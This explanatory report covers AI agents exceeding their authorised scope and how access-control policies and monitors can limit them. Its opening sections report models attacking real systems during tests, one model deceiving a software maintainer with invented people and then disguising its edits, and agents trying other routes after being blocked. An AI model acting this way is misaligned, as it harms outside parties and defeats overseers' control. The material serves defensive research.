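In a longer assessment, Anthropic (2026) revised its explanation and concluded that its models had shown two faults of their own. They interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. A company has an incentive to blame a misconfigured network rather than its models, so this revision deserves some weight. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. METR,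 an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

Much of the new evidence came from replays, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the original run, edited what it had in front of it, and checked whether it still went ahead. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11 percent of replays without signs of this and 88 percent with them. But it still acted outside its test environment in roughly 45 percent of replays, with or without those signs. It gave up the planned route every time only when a line stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet. In 22 percent of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

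Anthropic also tested a scope rule. It inserted a message with the sentence "Only the hosts, services, and accounts explicitly named in your task are in scope" and told the model to leave every other system alone. The result depended heavily on when the model had received the message:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
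| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The wording was the same every time, so ambiguity can't explain the drop from 90 to 40 percent. Anthropic suspects momentum, meaning that the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction given only a few turns earlier. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a scope rule in the opening prompt would soon have been hundreds of turns back.

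Anthropic inserted the reminder when Mythos 5 was already close to a harmful action, so such a rule might still have worked if given at the start. Anthropic later came closer to testing this with a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

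The other two models responded better to information. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Once the research model's instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In July, Anthropic had counted this model's original decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but that decision now looks lucky. Without the option to quit, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays that started when it recognised the real company.

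Anthropic's pre-release tests now include an exercise that cannot be solved within its scope. The company has also hardened its test environments, added monitors that can block actions as they happen, and set requirements for partners who test models without the usual safeguards.

### Two lists and an open connection

AISI's own incident, also in July 2026, is harder to classify because the prompt did contain a scope rule. AISI had seven models try to break into a simulated network, across 122 runs. By OpenAI's account, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI had left the internet connected so that the models could download tools, but it didn't explain how they were allowed to use the connection.

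AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Sol likewise picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

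In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

That project was on neither of AISI's lists. Given only those lists, the function from the first section would return "undetermined" for it. AISI meant to forbid everything outside the simulated network, and one more sentence would have made this explicit. Human security testers wouldn't need that sentence, because they know that a client's permission covers only what the client has named. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with safety training needed it.

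The wording does have a gap, but it seems unlikely to have caused the behaviour. Few readers of the two lists would conclude that deceiving strangers was allowed. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which would be surprising if it thought its actions were permitted. AISI is more cautious and describes the evidence on what the agent understood as mixed. The agent may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise.

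Part of the cause was an error in the prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But agents also went outside that scope in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI is now building finer network controls and tools to monitor tests as they run. Staff have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and AISI is adding checks that every task is correctly specified and can be solved in the intended way.

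### Would better wording have prevented it?

Some of these incidents would probably not have happened under a better prompt, but the evidence differs a good deal from case to case.

| Case | What the prompt could have added | Would that have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | The target's exact address, and a ban on everything else | Probably, since signs that the attack was unauthorised made it hold back much more often |
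| The research model that lost its target | Permission to end a broken task | Probably, if it had used the option as readily as in the replays |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's exercise | A closed list of permitted systems | Doubtful, given how quickly the reminder lost its effect |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise | A sentence limiting internet use to downloading tools | Doubtful, because it also deceived people when it had a permitted route to the solution |

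Of these cases, the company with the same name is the closest to a border dispute. A name shared by two things doesn't reliably identify either, just as coordinates without a datum don't reliably identify a place. The writer of the exercise and the model that attempted it had different targets in mind, and the text fitted both.

Some observers think the problem was a lack of technical restrictions, not the wording. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI on his blog, was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any restrictions on their network access. The developers' cyber classifiers were also switched off, so he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, and none of them tried to break out, but nothing prevented them from reaching anyone else's systems. Anthropic likewise believes that its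 incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been offline as intended.

This is a sound account of how to prevent these particular incidents, since a model that can't reach the internet can't attack anyone on it, however it interprets its instructions. But the account doesn't explain why different models behaved so differently with the same open connection. Training is the more likely explanation for that. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, but it found that adding training environments aimed at good conduct reduced the problem, and that its newest models show less of it. AISI seems to have moved in the same direction, since its October follow-up is titled *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

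The case for clearer wording is strongest for AI systems that need internet access. Security exercises can usually run offline, but an assistant needs a connection to book travel or order parts. Somebody has to write down which sites and accounts the assistant may use, and Anthropic's replays suggest that a sentence in the opening prompt is an unreliable way to set those limits.

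## Can a permission written in plain language be translated into a rule a computer can check?

A company can have a separate program check each of an AI system's actions against a formal rule, rather than rely on a sentence in the prompt to limit them. Someone first has to translate that sentence into the rule. For example, an office might give its AI assistant this permission: "The assistant may send the weekly summary to the project team."

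### The weekly summary

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) splits a permission into six parts: decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. If a permission lets an assistant send the weekly summary to the project team, the decision is "allow", the subject is the assistant, the action is sending and the resource is the weekly summary. None of the six parts covers recipients, so "to the project team" becomes a condition. The permission gives no purpose, and it gives no time unless "weekly" means the assistant may send only one summary a week.

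That leaves several things undefined:

- Who is on the project team, and as of when?
- Do attachments count as part of the summary?
- How does the computer recognise the weekly summary: by its file name, its folder or a label?
- May the assistant send it twice in the same week?
- Does permission to send it to the team rule out sending it to anyone else?

Strictly speaking, "may" forbids nothing. Policy languages usually deal with the last question by refusing every request that no rule allows. In Rego, the language of an open-source decision program called Open Policy Agent, the permission could look like this:

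```rego
package mail
default decision := "refuse"
in_scope if {
    input.subject == "assistant"
    input.action == "send"
    input.resource == "weekly_summary"
    every person in input.recipients { person in data.project_team }
}
decision := "send" if { in_scope; count(input.attachments) == 0 }
decision := "ask" if { in_scope; count(input.attachments) > 0 }
```

Here `input` describes the email the assistant wants to send, and `data` holds the company's list of team members. An email is in scope only if all four conditions hold. The programmer who wrote this rule decided that the team means everyone on the list when the check runs, and that a person should decide about attachments. Another programmer might have let attachments through, just as the programmers in the speed-limit experiment wrote different programs for the same limit.

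| Case | Result | Is it what the office wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| The summary to two listed team members | send | Yes |
| The summary to a team member and a client | refuse | Yes |
| The draft budget to the whole team | refuse | Yes |
| The summary to the team, with a spreadsheet attached | ask | Undetermined: the sentence doesn't settle it |
| The summary to a colleague who joined yesterday and isn't on the list yet | refuse | Probably not |
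| The summary to a contractor who left on Friday but is still on the list | send | Probably not |

In the last two cases the code works as written, but the list is out of date. The rule also depends on whoever labels the document. If the assistant does that itself, it can send the draft budget by labelling it `weekly_summary`. Because the program checks each email separately, it would also let the assistant send the same summary 500 times a day. To limit the assistant to one a week, the program would need a record of earlier emails.

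Other policy languages would handle the example differently. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source, has "permit" and "forbid" rules. It allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Because Cedar can only allow or deny a request, the surrounding software would have to handle "ask". Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard from the US standards institute NIST, stores a policy as a graph. The nodes are groups of users and groups of resources, and the links show what each group of users may do to each group of resources.

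### Rules that pass their own tests

Most recent systems that automate this translation use a large language model. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that extracts the parts of a permission, checks them against an organisation's list of valid names and writes Rego code. It then generates tests for the code, both positive (requests the rule should allow) and negative (requests it should refuse).

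The two engineers, who work at Apple, ran Prose2Policy on 485 statements from ACRE, a dataset of access rules. It accepted 389 of them as clear permissions or prohibitions, and 371 of the resulting rules compiled. Of those, 305 passed their positive test and 367 passed their negative test. The engineers blame most of the positive-test failures on badly generated tests. They may be right, but the passes are also hard to interpret, because the system derives the tests from the same extracted parts as the rule.

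If it overlooked "to the project team" in the example, the rule would let the assistant send the summary to anyone. The rule would still pass a positive test in which the assistant sent the summary to a colleague, and a negative test in which it tried to send some other document. Negative tests are also easy to pass when the default is to refuse, since a rule that refused everything would pass them all. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to generate the tests independently for this reason.

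Their work on structured decomposition compares a similar system that has extra checks with a single prompt to the same model to write Rego code directly. They used the 372 ACRE statements for which the dataset lists a subject, an action and a resource. A rule counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style check and passed both kinds of test. The system got 50.3 percent right, and the single prompt got 15.3 percent right.

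Most of this difference comes from how often each method produced any code. The single prompt produced code for only 77 statements and scored 74.0 percent on those, against 90.9 percent for the system. The system rejected 166 statements because it found no clear subject, action or resource, although the dataset lists all three. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their definition of "correct" doesn't show that a rule means the same as the original sentence.

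The reported errors mostly make rules too broad. For example, a model drops "for their team" or turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. Errors in prohibitions are less obvious. For "nurses may not change prescriptions", a model may write code that just doesn't grant nurses permission. If someone later adds a rule that lets all clinical staff change prescriptions, nurses can change them too, because no explicit prohibition overrides the new rule. The single prompt produced an explicit prohibition in three of eight cases, and the system did in seven. For permissions limited to people's own records, the single prompt included the ownership condition in two of five cases, and the system did in all five.

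These samples are small, and the improvement on ownership comes partly from a check that looks for phrases such as "their own records" and requires a matching condition. The engineers have not yet added such checks for time limits, such as "during business hours", or for purposes. They consider purpose crucial for AI agents, and their system extracts it, but they don't report its accuracy separately. Purpose would be hard to enforce even with perfect extraction. If an assistant may read a calendar only to arrange meetings, the program can compare the stated purpose with the permitted one, but the stated purpose may come from the assistant itself.

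### Well formed but too broad

The NGAC systems show how little it can mean that a rule is well formed. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Text2NGAC*, used several language models to translate policy documents into a graph, and then ran five tests on it. The tests check that:

- every sentence appears in the graph;
- every link joins the right kinds of nodes;
- no rule both allows and forbids the same thing;
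- every automatic response has an event that triggers it;
- nothing appears twice.

To check the tests, the researchers deliberately put errors into correct graphs. The tests caught 99.7 percent of 918 structural errors. But in another 120 graphs, they replaced a resource with the broader category that contains it, so that someone entitled to see a patient's medical identifier could see the patient's whole record. The tests caught only 11 of these errors, or 9.2 percent.

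The low figure applies to one kind of error, and a special check that the researchers wrote for it caught 95 percent. But administrators should worry about this kind most, because it gives people access that nobody approved. The five tests miss it because "patient record" is a valid resource, and a rule about it is as well formed as a rule about the identifier. Similarly, if a translator wrote `any_document` instead of `weekly_summary`, the rule would still compile.

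### Translating the rule back into English

To catch such errors, a checker has to compare the rule with the original sentence. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, do this in a later system called NGAC-IR, which works in four steps:

1. For each sentence, a language model fills in a fixed template: who may, must or must not do what, to which resource, under which condition. A formal grammar prevents it from writing anything that doesn't fit the template. (The filled-in template is the "intermediate representation" that gives the system its name.)
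2. An ordinary program with fixed rules turns the templates into an NGAC graph and links every rule to its source sentence.
3. The system writes each rule back as an English sentence, and a separate call to a language model judges whether the source states that rule. A few simple checks look for common misreadings.
4. A person reviews whatever the checks flag.

The older tests had mostly missed the 120 broadened resources, but the back-translation found 109 of them and flagged only 2.3 percent of the correct permissions. When the researchers ran all the checks on NGAC-IR's output for 714 sentences, the checks flagged 75 sentences, including 26 of the 31 whose output contained an error. If a reviewer corrected every flagged error, five sentences would still have faulty output. In three of those, the output had lost a condition but otherwise stayed close to the original wording, which probably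 made the errors hard to spot.

Habib and colleagues also changed how they measured accuracy. Earlier work, including their own, had counted an output as correct if it exactly matched an annotator's version. But two good annotators may write the same rule differently. One may name a resource `appointment_detail` and the other `appointment_details`. So the researchers compared each output with the source sentence and marked it as faithful or not, without knowing which system had produced it.

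| System | Exact match with the annotation | Faithful to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Text2NGAC | 97.3–99.6%, depending on the dataset | 90.2% |
| The same model as NGAC-IR, without the template | 44.7% | 90.3% |
| NGAC-IR | 44.5% | 95.7% |

(The system in the middle row had an advantage, because the researchers told it which type of rule each sentence contained.)

Text2NGAC's exact-match score may have overstated its accuracy. The score was at least 97.3 percent, which means the output differed from the annotation in at most about 19 of the 714 sentences, yet the later marking found errors in 70. If both figures describe the same output, about 50 of the annotations were themselves wrong by the later standard. Part of the reason may be that the later marking treated "is presented with a list" as permission to see the list, and some annotations may not have.

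The faithfulness score also includes outputs with minor problems, such as a name that is slightly too general. In an access rule, such a name can create a security hole. Only 77.0 percent of NGAC-IR's outputs had no problems. The researchers marked the outputs themselves, with help from a language model.

A faithful translation can still lose its conditions when a computer enforces it. NIST's reference software for NGAC, the Policy Machine, can't check conditions, so NGAC-IR's normal export keeps them only as comments. As a result, 98 of the 715 permissions applied at all times, though they should have been conditional. If a translator had stored "to the project team" as a condition, the assistant could have sent the summary to anyone. Habib and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions, so another program has to check them. The Policy Machine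 gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, but the researchers had worked out those answers from the graph, so this shows only that it enforces the graph as written.

Back-translation also can't fill gaps in the original sentence. The weekly-summary sentence doesn't mention attachments. If a rule doesn't mention them either, the judge will find that the two match, although the office hasn't decided whether the assistant may attach the budget.

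### Help-desk requests

People who ask for access tend to write less carefully than people who write policies. A researcher tells the IT help desk, "I need to do experiments with the robot arm", and the staff have to work out which service controls it. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 450 such requests. Network experts came up with 50 scenarios, each written at three levels of vagueness and in three styles. The requests concern an invented university network with about 1,000 users, 1,000 devices and more than 500 services.

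A model has to turn each request into a structured permission that names the user, the service, the permitted devices and any time limit. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected permission exactly. In a small part of the network, the best model, GPT-4.1, got 96.9 percent right and the worst got 24.2 percent. In larger networks, some models did much worse. The researchers then added a search step that picks out the users, devices and services relevant to a request, and the best result rose to 98.7 percent.

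The vagueness of a request affected accuracy much more than its style did. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 72.7 percent of the requests right when they included the ID numbers of the user and the service, but 9.3 percent when they only hinted at the problem, as in "gitlab is not working".

Even the best models were sensitive to wording. The researchers picked a scenario that at least one of the top two models often got wrong and ran each wording 100 times. One request asked for Vincent Parks to have access "from his PC" to a deployment server. GPT-4.1 got it right 99 times, while Qwen3.5 usually chose the wrong server. When the request described a lab technician who had written programs on his PC, GPT-4.1 got it right 38 times. It usually left out the restriction to that PC, which would have let the technician connect from any device.

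Every request in the benchmark has one right answer, and Wessner and colleagues left out requests that can't be resolved. So the benchmark measures how well a model finds the intended answer, but not whether it notices when there isn't one. A model could do very well on it and still let the assistant attach a spreadsheet without asking anyone.

In the proposed system, the translation takes effect only after the owner of the user's group and the owner of the service both approve it. The lab that runs the robot arm, for instance, would see who is asking for access to the arm. Requiring their approval limits the damage from a wrong translation, if the owners read the translation carefully.

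### When do a sentence and a rule agree?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, proposes a stricter test. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a text *N* and a formal policy *P* agree if they give the same decision in every state that the system can reach:

***N*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every request *x* in every reachable state**

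A program can calculate *P*(*x*) because a formal language has exact rules of interpretation, but somebody has to interpret English to determine *N*(*x*). A person can do that for a handful of cases, but not for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible recipient lists for a single email at a company with 1,000 employees. A language model can read more cases than a person but will misjudge some of them, so the result is a probability that the text and the policy agree.

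The sentence also doesn't cover attachments, so in the terms of the check function from the first section, *N* returns "undetermined" for the email with a spreadsheet. Cedar has to permit or refuse the email, so no Cedar policy can match the sentence in that case. The office has to decide whether to allow attachments before the sentence can be fully translated.

The position paper suggests three ways to weaken the test and treats each as an unsolved research problem. Developers could fix what the names in the text refer to, so that "the project team" always means a particular list. They could restrict the language of the text and the policy until the two can be compared reliably. NGAC-IR's template is a step towards this. The third option is to build translators with a guaranteed limit on how far the policy can depart from the text. The accuracy figures above do not provide such a guarantee,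 because an average of 95.7 percent does not show whether a particular sentence was translated correctly. The paper also notes that existing systems typically leave the translation to "an unvalidated LLM call".

### Showing people what a rule allows

Software can work out exactly what some formal policies allow. Nobody can calculate the intent behind a sentence, but a person can compare the software's result with what they meant.

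One tool for this is a solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. An administrator can use it to check whether the rule allows any email that reaches nobody on the team. The Rego rule above allows an email with no recipients, because it requires every recipient to be on the list and an email without recipients can't violate that condition. None of the six cases in the table would have revealed this flaw. It is harmless for an email, but if a rule that releases a payment once every assigned reviewer has approved it had the same flaw, it would release payments that had no assigned reviewer.

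Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use a solver while a model is still writing the policy. Before the model starts, a reviewer approves small pieces of the requirements, each linked to its source sentence. The system calculates two kinds of limit from the approved pieces. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling marks the most that it may allow:

**floor ⊆ policy ⊆ ceiling**

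For the weekly summary, the floor would contain emails to listed members without attachments, and the ceiling would exclude clients and other documents. Emails with attachments would lie between the two. If the policy crosses either limit, the solver returns an example request that shows the problem, and the model tries again but can't change the limits. If the text doesn't state whether its list of permissions is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. For the weekly-summary sentence, the answer would settle whether "may" means "may only". The floor and ceiling show which cases are undetermined, but the model can still decide those cases either way unless the reviewer settles them first.

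The researchers compared AutoCedar's policies with reference policies in 200 test cases. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 89.0 percent of them, compared with 66.0 percent when the same model wrote the policy directly. This is a stronger result than passing a few tests because the comparison covers every possible request, but it still depends on whether the reference policies express the right intent.

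AutoCedar also depends on the vocabulary the reviewer approves. In one of the paper's examples, a musician lets her band members download an album. If the system records "band member" as a job title, members of any band can download it. Once the reviewer has approved that vocabulary, no later check can find the mistake, because the vocabulary cannot express which band someone belongs to.

Asking a language model to explain the finished policy is easier, but less reliable than it looks. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested models on 587 policies written in the policy language of Amazon's cloud service. The reasoning models explained policies fluently and consistently, but correctly predicted whether a policy would allow particular requests only 59 to 68 percent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 percent,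 because half of the requests were allowed.

The researchers' own tool, PolicySummarizer, combines a language model with formal methods. It first works out the exact set of resources that a policy opens up and describes it as a pattern. For one short policy about a musician's files, this pattern was more than 4,000 characters long. A language model shortens it, and the tool then measures how similar the two patterns are by dividing the number of strings that match both by the number that match at least one:

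**similarity = |exact ∩ short| / |exact ∪ short|**

If the similarity is below a threshold that the user chooses, the tool returns the long version. In the musician's case, the short version fitted on one line and matched exactly. On the Amazon policies, 497 of 546 short patterns matched perfectly, but 27 had almost nothing in common with the exact one. The threshold removes those, but it is less useful against a small but serious omission, because the measure counts every string equally. A short version could leave out a single file of passwords and still score 0.99, so a user who cares about every file needs a threshold of 1.

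In a user study, people reviewed changes to policies. On the hardest part of the task, they were right 39 percent of the time when they read the raw policy and 93 percent of the time when they used the tool.

The paper also argues that writing policies with language models is a paradox. If the administrator's specification is complete and unambiguous, an ordinary program can translate it. If it is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's interpretation against. This is a good argument against trusting a one-step translation, but it doesn't show that models can't help. People often can't write a complete specification but can recognise a wrong case. AutoCedar, which shares two authors with this paper, gets much of its specification from the reviewer's answers to questions about small pieces of it.

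### A model that writes its own limits

In most of these systems, a language model writes the rule or a large part of it. If the rule is for an AI agent, the model that writes it may be the same one the agent runs on, or a similar one. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system close to this, in which a model turns an agent's instructions and tool definitions into Cedar policies that then control the agent. One checker tests the syntax and looks for contradictions, and another judges whether the policies reflect the intent of the instructions.

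If a model writes the rule that checks its own actions, the check could fail in two ways. The model might misread the permission in the same way twice. If it wrongly counts the client as part of the project team, it will write a rule that includes the client and later send the client the summary, and the check will pass. Or the model might be biased towards looser limits. Anthropic found that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on with a task, and a model with that tendency might also read its permissions broadly.

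There is a little evidence on whether models share misreadings. In NGAC-IR, the model that filled in the template was also the judge, and the checks found 26 of the 31 errors. They found 24 with a judge from another developer and 27 with both judges. Adding the second judge therefore caught only one more error, which suggests that most of the missed errors were hard for both models. But the second judge was also the weaker of the two, and five missed errors are too few to settle the question. There is even less evidence on whether models would write themselves looser rules. The evaluations discussed here measured unintentional mistakes, and both Text2NGAC and the help-desk benchmark exclude deliberate attacks.

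Researchers have proposed three main remedies. One is a fixed template, like NGAC-IR's, that limits what the model can write. The model can't give a document permission to read a person or add a hidden exception in code, but it can still write "all staff" where the original sentence has "the project team".

Another option is to write the rule in a language with formal semantics, so that a solver can work out what the rule allows, regardless of who wrote it. A model can explain a broad rule in a way that makes it sound narrow, but the explanation doesn't change what the solver finds. The solver needs something to compare the rule with, though, and if the same model wrote that too, the check still depends on the model's own interpretation of the permission.

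The most direct remedy is for a person to approve the scope. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. AutoCedar's reviewer can be a person or another language model, but only a person would fully answer the objection.

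Human approval is useful only if people understand what they are approving. The 39 percent figure in the user study is a reason not to show them raw code and ask them to click "accept". A short table of cases, like the one for the weekly summary, would be easier to judge, particularly if a solver supplied some of the cases. The person also has to approve the rule before the agent starts work, and the agent must not be able to edit the rule or the list of team members afterwards.

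This works well for permissions that people use repeatedly. The office can approve the weekly-summary rule once and use it for 52 emails a year. An agent that researches a question on 30 unfamiliar websites would need either 30 approvals, many of them in the middle of the task, or one approval so broad that it would hardly limit the agent.

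## Does a correct rule still hold when an AI agent acts?

Suppose the office has settled everything that the weekly-summary sentence left open. Its list of the ten team members is current, a person decides about attachments, and the manager has approved the rule. On Friday the assistant sends the summary to `project-team`, an address the office had added to the permitted recipients for convenience. The address is a mailing list, and a consultant from another company joined it in the spring. The check passes because the address is permitted, so the consultant gets the summary.

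The office wanted only the team to receive the summary, and the rule expressed that. But the program checked one address against a list, and that address stands for eleven people.

### Where the limit gets lost

The program that runs this check, called a reference monitor, receives only the name of a tool and the values the agent has filled in, such as a recipient and a message. Somebody has to supply the mapping from those values to the people, files and accounts they reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "trusted computing base" for the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, which are the monitor, the policy and the software that isolates the agent. The AI model is outside this base. The mapping belongs inside it, because if the mapping is wrong, the monitor applies a correct policy to the wrong people, files or accounts.

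The monitor also has to cover every route to the outside, a principle called complete mediation. Agents often look for another way when something blocks them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one interviewee who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own use of its coding agent. When an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check blocked it. If the office's monitor covered only email, the assistant could put the summary in a shared folder that the client can open.

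Even on a single route, a limit can disappear between components that each do their own job correctly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to one person. The system turns this into a credential that merely permits sending mail, and the mail service accepts the credential because it is valid. In the office, the loss looks like this:

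| Component | What it works with | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The weekly summary, for the ten team members | Nothing |
| Monitor | The address `project-team`, which is on the permitted list | The people behind the address |
| Credential | Permission for the assistant to send mail | The document and the recipients |
| Mail service | A valid credential and an address | The policy |
| Mailing list | Eleven subscribers | Which of them belong to the team |

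Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition on sets. In simplified form it is:

**effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the policy permits**

Both sides of the condition must use the same terms, so "sent to `project-team`" must first be rewritten as "delivered to these eleven people". The comparison then shows that the controls allow delivery to the consultant but the policy does not, so the condition fails. Controls stricter than the policy satisfy the condition but block some permitted work.

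The monitor could expand the mailing list into individual addresses before it decides. It would then have to send the summary to those addresses rather than to the list, because somebody might join the list between the check and the delivery. Neither step helps if a team member automatically forwards all mail to a private account.

The mail service can't easily detect the mistake either. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who requests a task, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. This can create a "confused deputy", an intermediary that uses its own authority for somebody who lacks it. A temporary worker who isn't allowed to write to clients could ask the assistant to do it, and the mail service would receive only the assistant's valid credential.

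### Describing what a call touches

The application usually knows best what a request will do. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, therefore ask each application to provide a permission function, which takes a call with its actual values and returns the permissions it needs. If an agent asks a calendar for all events from 1 January to 15 February 2026, the function returns read access to those dates. AC4A subtracts whatever the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains:

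**needed − granted = ∅**

The calendar can require permission for exactly 46 days or round up to two whole months, which is 59 days. If the user has granted exactly 46, rounding up blocks a legitimate request. The opposite error is worse because if the function reported only January, the agent could read half of February without permission, and AC4A has no independent way to detect this.

The paper's sample function for a calendar shows how easily such errors arise. It chooses the type of access by looking for words in the call's name. "Create" or "add" means creating, "update" or "edit" means writing, and a name without any of the listed words counts as reading. A call named `delete_event` would therefore need only read access, while `get_address` would need create access, because "address" contains "add". The sample is only a demonstration, but Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining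 these mappings from calls to access types the main practical limitation of their system. They tested the system in case studies, including one in which an agent books a flight, but not on a benchmark.

Zhou and Zhang propose a broader description, called an effect contract, that would list the resources a tool operation may access, the data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in other systems. A contract for the office's mail tool might state that the tool delivers to every current subscriber of a mailing list, including outsiders. The monitor could check this against the policy before the assistant sends anything. A permission function describes the access one call needs, while a contract would also cover side effects, such as a copy the tool passes to a translation service.

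If an effect contract lists effects that the tool can't produce, the monitor will block harmless work. If it omits effects that the tool can produce, the monitor will miss them. A supplier can also change what a tool does without changing its name or inputs. To catch such changes, Zhou and Zhang suggest running trials in isolation, tracking outgoing data and comparing versions. They present effect contracts as a direction for research, not a finished system.

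Most tools have no such descriptions, but a language model could read each tool's documentation and guess its effects. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 120 tools, many deliberately difficult. When Yan simulated rules that banned one kind of action, such as deleting or spending, the model failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person lowered the first figure to 11 percent but raised the second to 7 percent. The model also classified tools rather than individual calls, so it couldn't tell an email to the team from an email to a client. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

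### Limits that depend on earlier actions

Some limits can't be checked from the current request alone. Suppose the office lets two purchasing agents, A and B, spend a total of $500 a month. Orders of $180, $240 and $120 are each well below the limit but add up to $540, so the monitor needs a record of earlier orders. It also has to set money aside for orders that are under way:

**spent + reserved + new order ≤ 500**

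| Event | Calculation | Decision | Spent | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A orders for $180, and the shop confirms | 0 + 0 + 180 = 180 | Allow | $180 | $0 |
| B orders for $240, but no reply arrives | 180 + 0 + 240 = 420 | Allow | $180 | $240 |
| A wants to order for $120 | 180 + 240 + 120 = 540 | Refuse | $180 | $240 |
| B repeats its order under the same order number, and the shop confirms the original | No new money needed | Allow | $420 | $0 |
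| A wants to order for $70 | 420 + 0 + 70 = 490 | Allow | $420 | $70 |

If the monitor had released the $240 when no reply came, it would have allowed A's order for $120, and the office would have spent $540. The monitor also has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could find $80 left and each spend $70.

Banks and online shops solved much of this long ago, but Zhou and Zhang explain why agents make it harder. Conventional software repeats a failed order with the same order number, so the shop can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead split the order in two or try another shop. The reservation still protects the $500 limit, but it may block a purchase the office would have accepted. Some research systems track budgets and earlier actions, but in their review Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main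 unsolved problems.

The rule "You may read the contract but not forward it" also depends on history. When the assistant writes to a client, the monitor has to determine whether the text contains anything from the contract. A crude solution is to block all outside mail once the assistant has opened the contract, but this would also stop a message that only confirms a meeting. Information-flow control is more precise. It labels each piece of data and carries the label over to anything computed from it, so a sentence based only on the calendar could still go out. However, a language model processes everything in its context together, which makes it hard to establish which source a sentence came from. The CaMeL system avoids part of this problem by separating planning from data processing and using an ordinary program to track which values depend on which. According to *Progent* (Shi, He and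 colleagues, 2025), this approach requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how much useful work the agent does.

### What a program can decide

A program can check limits on recipients, paths, amounts and times by comparing two values, once the mapping is right. It can't check limits on purpose, harm and necessity this way, because they have no such values to compare.

| Limit | What the program can compare | What can still go wrong |
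|---|---|---|
| Only to these ten people | The mailboxes behind an address, with the list | A recipient forwards the message |
| Only files in the reports folder | The file's actual location, with the folder | A shortcut in the folder leads to a file elsewhere |
| At most $500 a month | Spent, reserved and new amounts, with the limit | An order's outcome is unknown |
| Only during office hours | The clock, with the permitted hours | A queued message goes out at midnight |
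| Only to arrange meetings | The purpose the agent gives, with the permitted one | The agent gives the wrong purpose |
| Nothing harmful | A list of actions known to be risky | A harmless-looking action does damage |
| Only what the task needs | The permissions a plan requires, with those granted | A different plan would have needed less |

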